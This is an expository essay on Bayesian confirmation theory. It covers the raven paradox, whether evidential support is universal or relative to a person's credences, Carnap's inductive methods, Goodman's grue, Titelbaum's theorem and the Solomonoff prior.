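The bird's colour does count in favour of the hypothesis, but it contributes only 0.004 decibans, while the fact that the bird is a crow contributes −10. Good thought this explained why Nicod's condition seems true. When we imagine checking whether crows are black, we tend to imagine that we already have a crow and are about to see its colour.

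In the same two worlds, a random bird that turns out not to be a crow supports "all crows are black", even though a black crow counts against it. Such a bird would usually be judged irrelevant, but here it favours the hypothesis by a factor of about 1.0009, because other birds make up a slightly larger share of the birds in the first world than in the second.

### Hempel's reply and Good's newborn

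Hempel (1967), in *The White Shoe*, replied that Good had changed the evidence. Nicod's condition concerns the sentence "c is a crow and is black" without any other information, while Good's evidence also includes a description of the two worlds and how the bird was picked. Hempel thought it obvious that a larger body of evidence can count against a hypothesis even if it includes an instance, as "c is a black crow, and d is a crow that is not black" does. But he found it "undeniable" that the instance by itself supports the hypothesis.

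Hempel was right that Good had not shown what happens with no background, since Good's example refutes only the claim that instances support generalizations on *every* background. But Hempel's comparison with a second crow is misleading. A crow that is not black refutes the hypothesis whatever colour the other crow is, whereas Good's description of the two worlds leaves the hypothesis open, and its probability drops only when the bird turns out to be a black crow. Hempel was again asking what the evidence E and the background K together confirm, when the question was what E confirms given K. Fitelson adds that Hempel's original warning was against prior knowledge of the object itself, such as that it is ice. It is not clear that this excludes statistics about the whole population of birds.

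In *The White Shoe Qua Herring Is Pink*, Good (1968) took up the challenge of finding a counterexample with no background. He imagined an infinitely intelligent newborn baby with built-in logic, English and subjective probabilities but no experience. The baby works out a detailed definition of a crow and thinks it very unlikely that anything fits it. If there are no crows, "all crows are black" is true, since logicians count a generalization about nothing as true. So the baby is almost certain that all crows are black. But if crows do exist, they may well come in several colours. Learning of even one black crow would therefore make the baby less confident that all crows are black.

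Suppose the baby gives a probability of 99% to there being no crows and divides the remaining 1% equally between a world where all crows are black and one where half of them are. The probability that all crows are black is then 99.5%. A random object turns out to be a black crow. This rules out there being no crows, and the observation is twice as probable if all crows are black as if half are, so the probability that all crows are black falls to 67%.

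The fall depends on counting the generalization as true when there are no crows. If "all crows are black" also meant that there are crows, its probability would rise from 0.5% to 67%. Hempel considered this reading in 1945 and rejected it for scientific laws, because "all sodium salts burn yellow" would no longer be equivalent to "whatever does not burn yellow is not a sodium salt", and because some laws concern conditions that may never occur. This reading also would not change the result for Good's two worlds, since both contain crows.

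Fitelson and Hawthorne call the newborn example "rather lame". Nothing in it shows that a rational baby must start with these probabilities. Suppose another baby gives only a 1% probability to there being no crows and divides the other 99% equally between the same two worlds. For this baby, the black crow raises the probability that all crows are black from 50.5% to 67%. K is empty for both babies, but their probability functions differ, so an empty K does not determine which P to use.

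Deciding what a black crow supports with no background requires a theory of which probabilities are right before any experience. Maher had such a theory, based on Carnap's idea of logical probability. Fitelson reports that Maher reversed his earlier view in 2004, when he proved that Nicod's condition can fail on a tautological background. Maher's informal example is "all unicorns are white". We are nearly certain this is true because we are nearly certain there are no unicorns. Finding a white unicorn would make a unicorn of another colour easier to believe in.

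The proof also counts against the philosopher W. V. Quine's proposal to restrict Nicod's condition to natural kinds, whose members resemble one another enough to support generalizations. "Raven" and "black" would qualify, but "non-raven" and "non-black" would not, so white shoes would no longer confirm anything about ravens. Maher's counterexample works for natural kinds too.

Fitelson thinks that Maher answered Hempel's challenge, almost forty years after Hempel made it. He is right if logic fixes some probabilities, but most contemporary Bayesians deny that it fixes any. If they are right, there is no single answer to what a black crow supports with no background, as the example of the two babies shows. Either way, Hempel was wrong that an instance by itself must support its generalization.

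### A test for when support can reverse

A short calculation shows when the direction of support depends on the background. H and E can each be true or false, which gives four combinations. Write their probabilities on some background as

- a = P(H and E)
- b = P(H and not-E)
- c = P(not-H and E)
- d = P(not-H and not-E).

E supports H when P(H | E) is greater than P(H), that is, when a/(a + c) > a + b. Multiplying out gives a > a(a + b + c) + bc. Since the four probabilities add up to 1, this simplifies to

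a × d > b × c.

So E supports H exactly when the two "matching" combinations have a greater product than the two "mismatched" ones.

If H entails E or E entails H, logic rules out a mismatched combination. Then b × c is zero, and E supports H on every background that leaves both H and E open. If logic rules out a matching combination instead, E counts against H on every such background.

If all four combinations are possible, E can support H or count against it, depending on the background. The background "if E is true, so is H" makes c zero, so E supports H. The background "at least one of H and E is true" makes d zero, so E counts against H, even though this background is consistent with both. These backgrounds are artificial, but they show that no such pair has a fixed direction of support. Good's two worlds are a less artificial example.

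"This bird is a black crow" and "all crows are black" are a pair of this kind. Both can be true, and both are false if the bird is a white crow. The hypothesis can also be true while the bird is a sparrow, or false because some other crow is white while this bird is a black crow. A black crow can therefore count for the hypothesis or against it.

If we already know that the bird is a crow, however, the hypothesis entails that it is black, so b is zero and finding that it is black can never count against the hypothesis. This explains why the colour in Good's example had a factor above 1. But the result holds only when the background includes the fact that the bird is a crow.

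Rinard's *A New Bayesian Solution to the Paradox of the Ravens* gives a version that does not need even that. "All ravens are black" entails that any given object is not a non-black raven. Learning only this about an object supports the hypothesis on every background that did not already make it certain that the object is not a non-black raven. That includes a tautological background, as long as the hypothesis has a probability above 0, so an observation can support a hypothesis with no background at all. The support comes from eliminating a possible counterexample, and a white shoe provides it as well as a black raven does if all we learn is that the object is not a counterexample.

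This kind of support has limited use because it need not extend to objects we have not seen. In the earlier example of three marbles, under each of the three probability functions, a red first marble doubles the probability that all three marbles are red. But whether it makes the second marble more likely to be red, less likely or neither depends on the function. To draw a conclusion about the next marble, or the next raven, we need an assumption about how the cases are related.

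*A Neglected Response to the Paradoxes of Confirmation* proposes that the assumption has to be about causes. On this view, green emeralds support "all emeralds are green" only if we believe that something about emeralds makes them green. Otherwise the evidence entails that the emeralds we have seen are green, but gives no reason to expect the same of the others. But under Carnap's function, drawing a red marble first also raises the probability that the next one is red, and the function does not mention causes. So some assumption is necessary, whether in K or in P, but it need not be causal.

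The paper also repeats an example from the philosopher Mark Sainsbury that shows how easily extra detail can reverse support. The hypothesis is that all snakes live outside Ireland. Each snake found elsewhere is an instance of this hypothesis, but the more snakes we find thriving in all sorts of environments, the less likely it seems that Ireland has none. Learning only that a certain snake lives outside Ireland would support the hypothesis. But we usually learn where the snake lives, and the hypothesis does not entail that it lives in, say, Wales. A snake in Wales may count against the hypothesis by showing that snakes can live in a climate like Ireland's.

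### The ravens against our actual background

Most contemporary Bayesians judge the white shoe against what we know about the world, rather than with no background. They usually conclude that it supports "all ravens are black" by an amount too small to notice. The standard argument concerns an object picked at random from the whole universe. It assumes that non-black things far outnumber ravens, and that whether all ravens are black doesn't affect the probability of picking a raven or the probability of picking something non-black.

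Suppose that one object in 1,000 is a raven and 90% of objects are not black. Suppose also that if not all ravens are black, one raven in ten is some other colour. The table gives the resulting Bayes factors for "all ravens are black", along with those from an alternative that Rinard prefers.

| Object picked | Probability if not all ravens are black | Probability if all are: standard | Bayes factor: standard | Probability if all are: Rinard | Bayes factor: Rinard |
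|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black raven | 0.0009 | 0.0010 | 1.11 | 0.0010 | 1.11 |
| Non-black raven | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-black non-raven | 0.8999 | 0.9000 | 1.0001 | 0.8999 | 1 |
| Black non-raven | 0.0991 | 0.0990 | 0.999 | 0.0991 | 1 |

On the standard assumptions, a white shoe supports the hypothesis that all ravens are black, but only very slightly. A black shoe counts slightly against it, which Rinard objects is just as absurd as the original paradox. She therefore drops the assumption that the number of non-black things is independent of the hypothesis. On her account, learning that all ravens are black should slightly raise our estimate of how many black things there are, but leave our estimate of how many ravens there are unchanged. Shoes of any colour then make no difference to the hypothesis. Peter Vranas had also argued that Bayesians had given no good reason for the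 assumption that Rinard drops.

Fitelson and Hawthorne show that a weaker claim, that a black raven supports the hypothesis *more* than a white shoe does, needs neither independence assumption. Let r be how many times as probable it is that the object is non-black as that it is a raven, if all ravens are black. Let q be the same ratio if they are not all black, and let p be the probability that a raven is black in that case. As long as none of the relevant possibilities has a probability of zero, the black raven does better exactly when

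q − (1 − p) > p × r.

In the example, q and r are both 900 and p is 0.9, so the condition holds because 899.9 is greater than 810. The Bayes factor for one black raven is only about 1.11 times that for one white shoe. But this advantage multiplies with each observation, so the factor for 100 black ravens is about 37,200 times that for 100 white shoes.

The condition depends on the background, and it fails in Good's two worlds. If none of the other birds is black, q is about 999 and p × r is about 9,990. In that case, a white gull supports "all crows are black" more than a black crow does.

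Karmon (2026) argues in *Have Bayesians Solved the Paradox of the Ravens?* that standard treatments do not solve the paradox, because tiny amounts of support add up. In the example, if all ravens are black, we should expect to see 900 non-black non-ravens for every black raven. The combined factor for those 900 is about 1.105, nearly as large as the black raven's 1.111. Karmon imagines a grandmother who lived more than twice as long as her grandson and never saw or heard about a raven's colour. If shoes, tables and apples had given him as much support as ravens had, she would have had better evidence than he does that all ravens are black.

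Karmon shows that the standard assumptions avoid this result only with very strange priors. For the non-black non-ravens to contribute less than 1% as much as the black ravens, we would have to think that if not all ravens are black, then practically none are. In that case, a raven would have to be about as unlikely to be black as someone is to win the lottery six times in a row. Karmon then extends the argument to any treatment on which black ravens and white shoes both support the hypothesis, but white shoes only negligibly.

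The argument shows that the small size of the effect cannot by itself explain why white shoes seem irrelevant. The grandmother example is less convincing, because she would have seen black shoes as well. Karmon mentions that black non-ravens, taken together, count appreciably against the hypothesis on the standard assumptions. In the example, we should expect 99 of them for every black raven, with a combined factor of about 0.905. This almost exactly cancels the factor of 1.105 from the non-black ones. If the grandmother saw things of different colours in their usual proportions, she learned practically nothing about ravens.

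Karmon concludes that a non-black non-raven, such as a white shoe, must give no support at all, and that prior probabilities cannot explain why. Rinard's priors do give it a factor of exactly 1, which means no support. Karmon replies that a view about natural kinds explains this result, since Rinard chooses these priors because "raven" is a more natural kind than "black". But priors need some basis, and a Bayesian can accept that these are based on a view about what sort of thing a raven is. In that case the white shoe's irrelevance, which seemed obvious before any theory, also depends on background assumptions.

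## The view that evidential support is a universal relation

Someone can accept everything said so far about background assumptions and still hold that evidential support is the same for everyone. Williamson illustrates this in *E = K, but what about R?*. Suppose a reliable device gives us information about a whole number from 1 to 100, with every number equally likely. Learning that the number is either 50 or an odd number below 50 raises the probability that it is odd from 1/2 to 25/26. But if we already know that it is either 50 or an odd number above 50, the same information leaves 50 as the only possibility, and the probability that the number is odd falls from 25/26 to 0.

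The background reverses the effect of the evidence, but the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. "This is evidence that the number is odd" is incomplete until we specify what else we know, and then everyone who calculates correctly gets the same answer. Universalists about support think that all evidence is like this. Support varies with the background K, but if E supports H given K, that is true for everyone, including people who don't believe K.

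### The comparison with entailment

"Socrates is a man" does not entail "Socrates is mortal" without the further premise that all men are mortal. An argument from the first to the second therefore has an unstated premise, but this doesn't mean that entailment varies from person to person. Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* treats evidence in the same way. It takes probability to be a relation between propositions, with entailment as the extreme case in which one proposition gives another a probability of 1.

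The comparison also gives a reason to write K into every formula instead of building it into P. In *Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Hawthorne argues that leaving out what we are certain of hides what the hypothesis depends on. "If E, then A" does not entail A by itself, and being certain of E does not change that. Hawthorne thinks a logic of confirmation should be as strict and list E among the premises however certain we are of it.

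Frank Ramsey replied to Keynes in 1926 that the probability relations Keynes described did not seem to exist. He argued that if they did, people should agree about them in the simplest cases, but nobody can say how probable it is that one thing is red given only that another thing is. Maher (2005), in *Confirmation Theory*, answers that people do agree about some simple cases. Given only that a ball is either white or black, almost everyone puts the probability that it is white at 1/2. They also agree about Ramsey's example, since nobody claims to know a precise number for it.

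Another objection concerns the *principle of indifference*, which gives equal probabilities to alternatives when the evidence does not favour any of them. Suppose a factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. If we are indifferent between edge lengths, the probability that the next cube has an edge of 1 cm or less is 1/2. A cube with an edge of 1 cm or less is also a cube with a volume of 1 cubic centimetre or less, but volumes go up to 8 cubic centimetres, so if we are indifferent between volumes, the probability is 1/8. Keynes held that many probabilities have no numerical value, and Maher suggests that this is true wherever two applications of the principle conflict and seem equally natural. This keeps the relation consistent but makes it less informative.

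### Support without belief

Maher argues that these probabilities are more than degrees of belief because we defend them differently. If someone challenges my claim that a theory is probable on the evidence, I have to point to features of the evidence, not prove that I believe the theory strongly. These probabilities are not physical probabilities either. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, the physical probability of heads is 0 or 1 and we don't know which, but the probability given what we know is 1/2.

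Climenhaga (2023), in *Epistemic probabilities are degrees of support, not degrees of (rational) belief*, adds an argument from a case in which someone reasons with a probability that matches none of his actual credences. Clark draws a white ball from an urn of three balls and puts it back. He then learns that a coin flip had selected this urn from two, the first with one white ball and the second with two. He calculates a probability of 1/3 that he drew from the first urn. His calculation uses the probability of drawing a white ball from that urn, which is also 1/3. But his credence that the ball was white is already 1, and he had no credences about the two urns before he heard about them. Climenhaga concludes that Clark is reasoning about how strongly one proposition supports another. To answer the objection that 1/3 is the credence Clark *should* have had earlier, Climenhaga gives another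 case in which someone has no credences until after the draw.

Even if this argument succeeds, it does not show that support is universal. Climenhaga is careful to leave open whether there is only one support function. There could be several, with each person free to choose between them, or a different one for each person. The degrees of support might even be frequencies that we could discover only by experience. Hawthorne also distinguishes support from belief, but allows scientists to use different support functions when they disagree about how plausible a theory was to begin with. Universalists need the further claim that one function is right for everyone. (This is closely related to the uniqueness thesis, that a body of evidence allows only one rational credence in a proposition.)

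In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson starts with a single probability function that measures the plausibility of hypotheses before any investigation. A person's evidence is everything they know, and the probability of a hypothesis on their evidence is its initial probability conditional on all of it. The function is the same for everyone, so the probability of a hypothesis on two people's evidence can differ only if they know different things.

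Williamson uses Holocaust denial to show why he wants a standard of evidence that doesn't depend only on what the believer accepts. If evidence were whatever seems true to someone, or whatever they take for granted, a sufficiently consistent and blinkered denier might have plenty of it. On Williamson's account they have very little, because evidence must be known and one can't know what is false. But true evidence can still mislead. If someone skilfully frames an innocent woman, her guilt may be highly probable given the facts about fingerprints and testimony.

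### Good evidence and reasonable mistakes

In 1883 the physicist Heinrich Hertz passed cathode rays between electrically charged plates, saw no deflection, and took this as evidence that the rays carried no charge. In 1897 J. J. Thomson repeated the experiment with a better vacuum, and the rays bent. The gas left in Hertz's tube had masked the effect. Did Hertz nonetheless have evidence that the rays carried no charge?

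Peter Achinstein's *The Book of Evidence* (2001) distinguishes two answers. Relative to Hertz's *epistemic situation*, meaning what he knew and could reasonably believe in 1883, the result was evidence that the rays had no charge. Anyone in that situation would have been justified in believing this, whether or not they did. But the result was not objectively good evidence, because it was not a good reason to believe the conclusion, regardless of what Hertz could have known. Achinstein's strictest kind of evidence also requires that the hypothesis be true.

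A universalist can explain the case by comparing support to entailment. The result supports "the rays have no charge" given K, where K includes the assumption that the vacuum was good enough. This relation held in 1883 and still holds, just as an argument stays valid when we find out that one of its premises is false. The mistake was the assumption about the vacuum. So to tell whether someone has good evidence, we need to know whether their background assumptions are true, as well as what the evidence supports given those assumptions.

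Achinstein's own definition of evidence differs from the relevance sense of support. As Maher summarises it, H must be probable given E, and it must also be probable that there is an explanatory connection between them. Maher objects that E could then be evidence for H even though it lowers H's probability.

### Carnap's method

If one function is right for everyone, we should be able to describe it at least partly, and Carnap tried to construct it. He began with a simple language containing names for individuals and predicates for their basic properties. A *state description* specifies which of these properties each individual has, so it describes one complete way things could be. Carnap gave each state description a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the state descriptions in which it is true, and conditional probabilities follow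 in the usual way.

The earlier example of three marbles worked in this way. Its eight arrangements were the state descriptions, and different weights gave different answers about the second marble. In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952), Carnap described a whole family of weightings with one formula. Suppose that each individual belongs to one of k categories, and that s of the n individuals observed so far belong to a particular one. The probability that the next individual belongs to it is

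(s + λ/k) / (n + λ).

The number λ (lambda) is at least 0 and sets how slowly we learn from experience. The formula is a weighted average of the observed frequency, s/n, with weight n, and the initial probability, 1/k, with weight λ. The result is the same as if we had started with λ imaginary observations spread evenly over the categories.

With two categories and 9 successes in 10 trials, λ = 2 gives (9 + 1)/12, or about 0.83, while λ = 10 gives (9 + 5)/20 = 0.70.

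| λ | Next success after 9 in 10 | Next success after 900 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.899 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.896 |
| 1,000 | 0.504 | 0.70 |

As data accumulate, the predictions from any two finite values of λ converge. But for any sample, setting λ equal to the sample size gives 0.70. All these values of λ are consistent with the probability axioms, so if one function is privileged, something other than the axioms must determine which one.

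Carnap himself showed why logic is unlikely to determine the value of λ. The value that minimizes average squared error depends on how uniform the world is. With two categories, if 90% of all cases are successes, the best value is about 0.56. If 60% are, it is 24, and if exactly half are, it is best to ignore the observed frequency. Choosing λ therefore amounts to a guess about the world. Carnap compared it to choosing an instrument, which people may do for different practical reasons.

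The disagreement is smaller if we ask only about the direction of support. For every finite λ above 0, a success makes another success more probable. Universalists could therefore say that the direction is universal and only the amount is open. In the marble example, one function did make a second red marble less probable after the first, but no λ in Carnap's range produces that function. It gives the probabilities for drawing without replacement from a bag of six marbles, three of them red. A universalist would say that this information about the bag belongs in K, and that building it into P wrongly treats a fact as logic.

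That is a good reply to the marble case, but Carnap's functions also have results that are hard to accept. Suppose we know that one dog is large and another is small, and then learn that the large one barks. This should give us some reason to expect the small one to bark. Maher points out that it gives none on Carnap's functions, because they place large barking dogs and small barking dogs in separate categories and treat any two categories as equally unlike. Carnap looked for functions that would handle such analogies better, but in his last work he was undecided about how to proceed. Maher defends a solution for two properties, but says that nobody has found an adequate one for more than two.

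Defining a probability function does not make it the right measure of support. Anyone can stipulate one, and statements of its values are then true by definition and independent of experience. Maher accepts that logical probabilities of this sort undeniably exist, but every value of λ gives one, so their existence does not favor any of them.

### Green and grue

Carnap's results also depend on the choice of categories. The function he preferred in 1950 sets λ equal to k, the number of categories. If 9 of the 10 marbles drawn so far are red, it gives the next marble a probability of about 0.83 of being red when the categories are "red" and "not red", and about 0.77 when they are "red", "blue" and "any other colour".

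Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) made a more radical version of this problem famous. Something is *grue* if it is observed before some future time t and is green, or is not observed before t and is blue. Every green emerald observed so far is also grue. But predicting that emeralds first observed after t will be grue means predicting that they will be blue.

Suppose every emerald is either green or blue. We have seen ten emeralds, all green, and will observe the next one after t. With the categories "green" and "blue" and λ = 2, the probability that the next emerald is green rises from 1/2 to 11/12. If we instead use the categories "grue" (green if observed before t, otherwise blue) and "bleen" (the opposite), all ten emeralds were grue. The same formula then gives a probability of 11/12 that the next emerald is grue, which means that it is blue. The probability that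 it is green falls from 1/2 to 1/12, so changing the categories reverses the direction of support even though the observations and the formula are the same.

Which words look artificial depends on which ones we start from. "Grue" looks artificial to us because its definition mentions a time, but someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention a time to define "green", as what is grue if observed before t and bleen otherwise.

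Maher shows that the problem also depends on K. On the functions he favours for two properties, if we know nothing about when two emeralds were observed, learning that one is grue makes it more probable that the other is. This fails only when K includes the information that one was observed before t and the other was not. Even then, learning that one is green makes it more probable that the other is green. (Maher defines grue using "not green" where Goodman has "blue".) But the result relies on "green" being one of the basic predicates. If the basic symbol means "grue" instead, the same mathematics implies that, given that information, learning that one is grue makes it more probable that the other is, while the corresponding claim about green fails. Maher concludes that the basic predicates must have intuitively simple meanings.

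### Titelbaum's theorem

One might hope that a cleverer formula would avoid this trouble. Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, proves that none can, if it judges evidence purely by the form of the sentences. The theorem is about *favouring*, a relation in which a body of evidence e favours one hypothesis, h₁, over another, h₂. It starts from three conditions:

- If e favours h₁ over h₂, it does not also favour h₂ over h₁.
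- In at least one case, e favours h₁ over h₂ even though the three are logically independent, so that every combination of truth and falsity is possible. Favouring therefore goes beyond entailment.
- Favouring treats all properties alike. If swapping predicates turns h₁ into h₂ and h₂ into h₁, and leaves e equivalent to what it was, then e favours neither.

The languages must be rich enough to express whatever matters to the case, and their basic sentences must be logically independent. Titelbaum also assumes that we can always find another independent property to add to a language. Given these assumptions, no relation meets all three conditions.

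One of Titelbaum's examples illustrates the proof. Someone has drawn a whole number from 1 to 10, and we learn that it is 5 or less. If the ten numbers were equally probable, this supports the claim that the number is odd, because it raises that claim's probability from 1/2 to 3/5. It does not support the claim that the number is from 4 to 7, because that probability stays at 2/5.

Now suppose someone has also tossed a coin, and we count "4 with heads" and "4 with tails" as separate possibilities, which makes eleven in all. If we exchange 1 with "4 with heads", 3 with "4 with tails", and 9 with 6, and leave the rest in place, "odd" becomes "between 4 and 7" and vice versa, while "5 or less" still covers the same possibilities. Titelbaum's proof shows how to construct a language in which such an exchange only swaps two predicates, so a rule that depends only on form must treat the two hypotheses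 alike. If the rule gives the eleven possibilities equal probability, for instance, the evidence raises both hypotheses from 5/11 to 1/2.

Splitting the 4 in two is strange only because we already think of the ten numbers as the right units. If we added the randomness of the draw to the evidence, Titelbaum's recipe would still apply, since it works for any three independent propositions that the languages can express. The theorem holds however the rule works, so it would also apply to the verdicts of someone who judges evidence by looking for the simplest theory or the best explanation.

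The theorem implies that evidence cannot favour one independent hypothesis over another unless something besides the evidence privileges certain properties. It does not show that this extra thing varies from person to person. A relation that favours green over grue for everyone, everywhere, violates only the third condition, which a universalist can reject. The theorem also does not apply to cases in which the evidence entails one hypothesis and rules out the other.

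The theorem also does not apply directly to relevance confirmation. Titelbaum notes that the proof needs two hypotheses that could both be false, whereas "E supports H" compares H with its own negation, and one of those must be true. But the theorem does apply indirectly, because "E supports h₁ and does not support h₂" is a relation that cannot hold in both directions. So on a theory of support that treats all properties alike, E can never support one of two such hypotheses and not the other, as we wanted it to in the example of the number.

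### Natural properties and reasonable priors

Philosophers who reject the third condition usually say that some properties really are special. Following David Lewis, many call them *natural* properties. Green is natural, or at least more natural than grue, so observing green emeralds supports the prediction that other emeralds are green, not that they are grue.

It is hard to say which properties are natural. The Aristotelians thought that objects naturally move in straight lines below the Moon and in circles above it, which looks as disjointed as grue. Newton and others later discovered that the same laws hold in both places. A sharp threshold does not make a property unnatural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation repeats Colin Howson's example of water, which is solid below 0 °C and liquid above it. If a natural kind can change with temperature, it is not clear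 why a change at a certain time should make grue unnatural.

Titelbaum argues that the difficulty is circular. If it is an empirical question which properties are natural, we have to answer it from our evidence. But we can't tell what our evidence favours until we know which properties are natural. In the late eighteenth century, chemists wanted to know whether "oxygen" or "phlogiston" named a real substance. They needed the evidence to answer that question, so they could not rely on the answer when judging the evidence. Adjusting the list of properties and the judgments about evidence until they fit together does not avoid the problem. Titelbaum proves that such a process can always reach the same correct result only if it favours certain properties from the start.

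One of two responses open to a universalist is to accept that the relation exists but that we can't work out when it holds. Williamson already accepts something similar about evidence itself. Someone who sees a mule painted to look like a zebra may have no way of knowing that "that is a zebra" is not part of their evidence. Titelbaum finds it hard to believe that we also can't tell what evidence favours. At some point the evidence favoured Copernicus over Ptolemy, and the Copernicans could tell that it did, even though they were badly wrong about the basic categories of astronomy. This is a fair objection to the claim that we can *never* tell. But a universalist might answer that many different lists of natural properties, including quite inaccurate ones, give the same result about Copernicus, so one could know that the evidence favoured him without knowing which list is correct.

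The other response is that we can tell, before looking at any evidence, that some hypotheses are more reasonable than others. Most modern defenders of degrees of support hold this view. They have given up Carnap's early hope that the form of sentences would be enough to determine support, and say that it also depends on what the sentences mean. Climenhaga reports that Williamson explicitly says the difference between green and grue is not formal. Hawthorne observes that for any theory, logicians can invent endless alternatives that fit all the data so far, and that scientists immediately reject most of them as contrived. Scientists reject these alternatives because of their content, and often give arguments for doing so.

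This fits how scientists behave, but it leaves open whether the judgments are universal. Hawthorne says they can draw on broad experience. If they do, they rest on background assumptions that a universalist ought to include in K. Even with those assumptions in K, something must still make some hypotheses more reasonable than others before any experience. Titelbaum thinks nobody has seriously explained how we could know this. Our sense of similarity depends partly on how our eyes and noses happen to work. For most of history, for example, "odourless" might have seemed a natural property, but the chemicals humans can smell have almost nothing in common scientifically.

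Maher would answer that we learn the concept of probability from examples, as we learn other concepts, and that competent speakers generally apply it correctly. If nearly everyone says that green emeralds support green predictions, that is good reason to think they do. This shows that people who share the concept can agree without a general rule, but not that a species with different senses and a different concept would be mistaken. Titelbaum concludes that favouring has to be relative to something about the person, such as their language or their prior probabilities.

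### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that depends on computation, and some of his followers think it solves the problem of induction. It applies to sequences of 0s and 1s, which can encode any data. The prior probability of a sequence is the chance that a computer's output begins with it if each bit of the computer's input is chosen by tossing a coin. A particular 10-bit program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of coming up, and longer programs are less likely. A sequence with a simple pattern, such as a million 1s, can be produced by a short program and so has a relatively high prior, while a sequence with no pattern has a very low one.

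The prior depends on the computer, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. But Solomonoff's machines are *universal*, which means that each can imitate any other when given a suitable program. If machine A needs 100 extra bits to imitate machine B, A's prior for any sequence is at least 1/2¹⁰⁰ of B's, however long the sequence is. B's advantage is therefore bounded by a constant, and the difference per bit shrinks towards zero as the data grow.

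In the terms used for Bayes factors, though, 100 bits are about 301 decibans, or a factor of 10³⁰. The constant also exists only once someone has fixed the two machines. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that if we start with a particular sequence and then choose the machines, the ratio between the two priors can be anything. Carnap's λ followed the same pattern, since more data brought the predictions from any two values closer together, but for every sample some value still gave a different prediction.

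*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) replies that the choice of machine is a problem only for short sequences. It suggests putting everything we already know, perhaps all of science, in front of the new data, so that the sequence is never short. This is the universalist's strategy of adding the background as a premise. It helps if we have settled on a reasonable machine, but for any fixed body of knowledge, some machines still give very different predictions. Sterkenburg adds that for any two of Solomonoff's predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. He can guarantee, however, that each predictor will, with probability 1, approach the true probabilities if a computable process generates the data.

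In an argument against Carnap published in 1963, Hilary Putnam showed that no computable method can learn to predict every computable sequence. Given any computable method of prediction, we can construct a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the method gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable, because the method is, but the method never learns to predict it. Solomonoff's predictors do learn every computable sequence, so they cannot be computable, and in practice people have to use approximations.

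*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that two defences of the Solomonoff prior are incompatible. Supporters answer the worry that the prior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine by saying that predictions from different machines converge in the long run. They answer the worry that the prior is uncomputable by saying that we can approximate it. But no computable approximation behaves in the long run as the exact prior does, so anyone who can calculate their predictions has to defend their choice of machine in some other way.

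## The view that evidential support is relative to a person's degrees of belief

Carnap and Solomonoff each arrived at a family of probability functions, with no way of choosing among them that everyone has to accept. *Subjective Bayesians* think no function is privileged. On their view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, any prior is acceptable unless it is incoherent, meaning it breaks the probability axioms or some other rule about how credences must fit together. Whether E supports H then depends on whose credences P represents, as well as on the background K.

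### A logic of consistency

Frank Ramsey argued in 1926 that we can measure a person's degrees of belief by the bets they would accept, and that the laws of probability extend the logic of consistency to degrees of belief. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently reached much the same view a few years later. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage, who called these probabilities "personal", derived them from rules for consistent preferences between actions.

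De Finetti (1974), in *Bayesianism*, held that "probability" properly means only degree of belief. This applies to posteriors as much as to priors, since a posterior is the same person's opinion at a later date. In his view, people who regret the loss of objectivity have lost only "a mere illusion". He thought a sensible person pays attention to frequencies, symmetries and analogies, but he denied that a formula could turn these into a number that everyone must accept.

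De Finetti also argued against statisticians who refuse to use priors. A decision rule is *inadmissible* if some other rule never does worse, whatever the facts are, and sometimes does better. Abraham Wald had shown that the admissible rules are those that maximize expected utility for some set of prior probabilities. So a statistician who rejects priors but follows an admissible rule makes the same decisions as someone with a particular prior, although the result does not favour one prior over another.

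The best-known philosophical defence of this position is Howson and Urbach's *Scientific Reasoning* (1993), which argues that scientists do reason by the probability axioms, and should. *Colin Howson (1945-2020)*, an obituary from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, highlights his comparison of these axioms to the laws of deductive logic. We can use deductive logic to find which beliefs cannot all be true together, but not to choose our premises. Similarly, suppose my credence in H is 0.5, and I give E a probability of 0.9 if H is true and 0.1 if it is false. The axioms then commit me to a credence of 0.9 in H given E, so 0.6 would be a mistake. But the three numbers I started with are like premises, and the axioms give no reason to criticize them. Howson's *Logic with numbers* (2007) presents the result as a logic that "does not pretend to be a theory of rationality".

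Howson and Urbach's account makes evidential support relative to a person's degrees of belief. Huber's *Subjective Probabilities as Basis for Scientific Reasoning?* quotes a passage in which they measure the support that evidence E gives hypothesis H by the effect one believes knowing E would have on one's degree of belief in H.

Clark Glymour objected that this makes scientific argument too personal, because someone arguing for a theory wants to persuade anyone who accepts the premises, not to report "any bit of autobiography". Eagle replies that Glymour asks more of an inductive logic than we ask of deductive logic. That reply is fair if we want only a logic, but it is less helpful if we want to know whether a fossil is evidence for a theory, because a consistent person could answer either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people have built substantive theories of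 inference on top of deductive logic, and that the comparison therefore suggests we should want something similar on top of the probability axioms.

Howson eventually gave up the subjective theory for a different reason. He objected that, on this theory, evidence we already know for certain can no longer raise our credence in anything, though it often seems to support new theories. Error Statistics' *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (2017) quotes his late verdict that the theory "must be accounted a failure" as a foundation for a logic of confirmation.

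### Opposed verdicts on the same report

Suppose a source tells two people, Ruth and Sam, that H is true. Ruth thinks the source is right 90% of the time, so for her the report has a probability of 0.9 if H is true and 0.1 if H is false. This gives a Bayes factor of 9 for H. Sam thinks the source states the opposite of the truth 90% of the time, so for him these probabilities are reversed and the Bayes factor is 9 against H. If both began with a credence of 50% in H, Ruth moves to 90% and Sam to 10%, and neither has broken any rule of probability.

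A universalist will answer that Ruth and Sam have different background assumptions. Ruth can agree that the report would count against H if the source were a habitual liar, and Sam can agree that it would support H if the source were accurate. On this reading, they disagree about the source but agree about what the report supports under a given assumption about the source.

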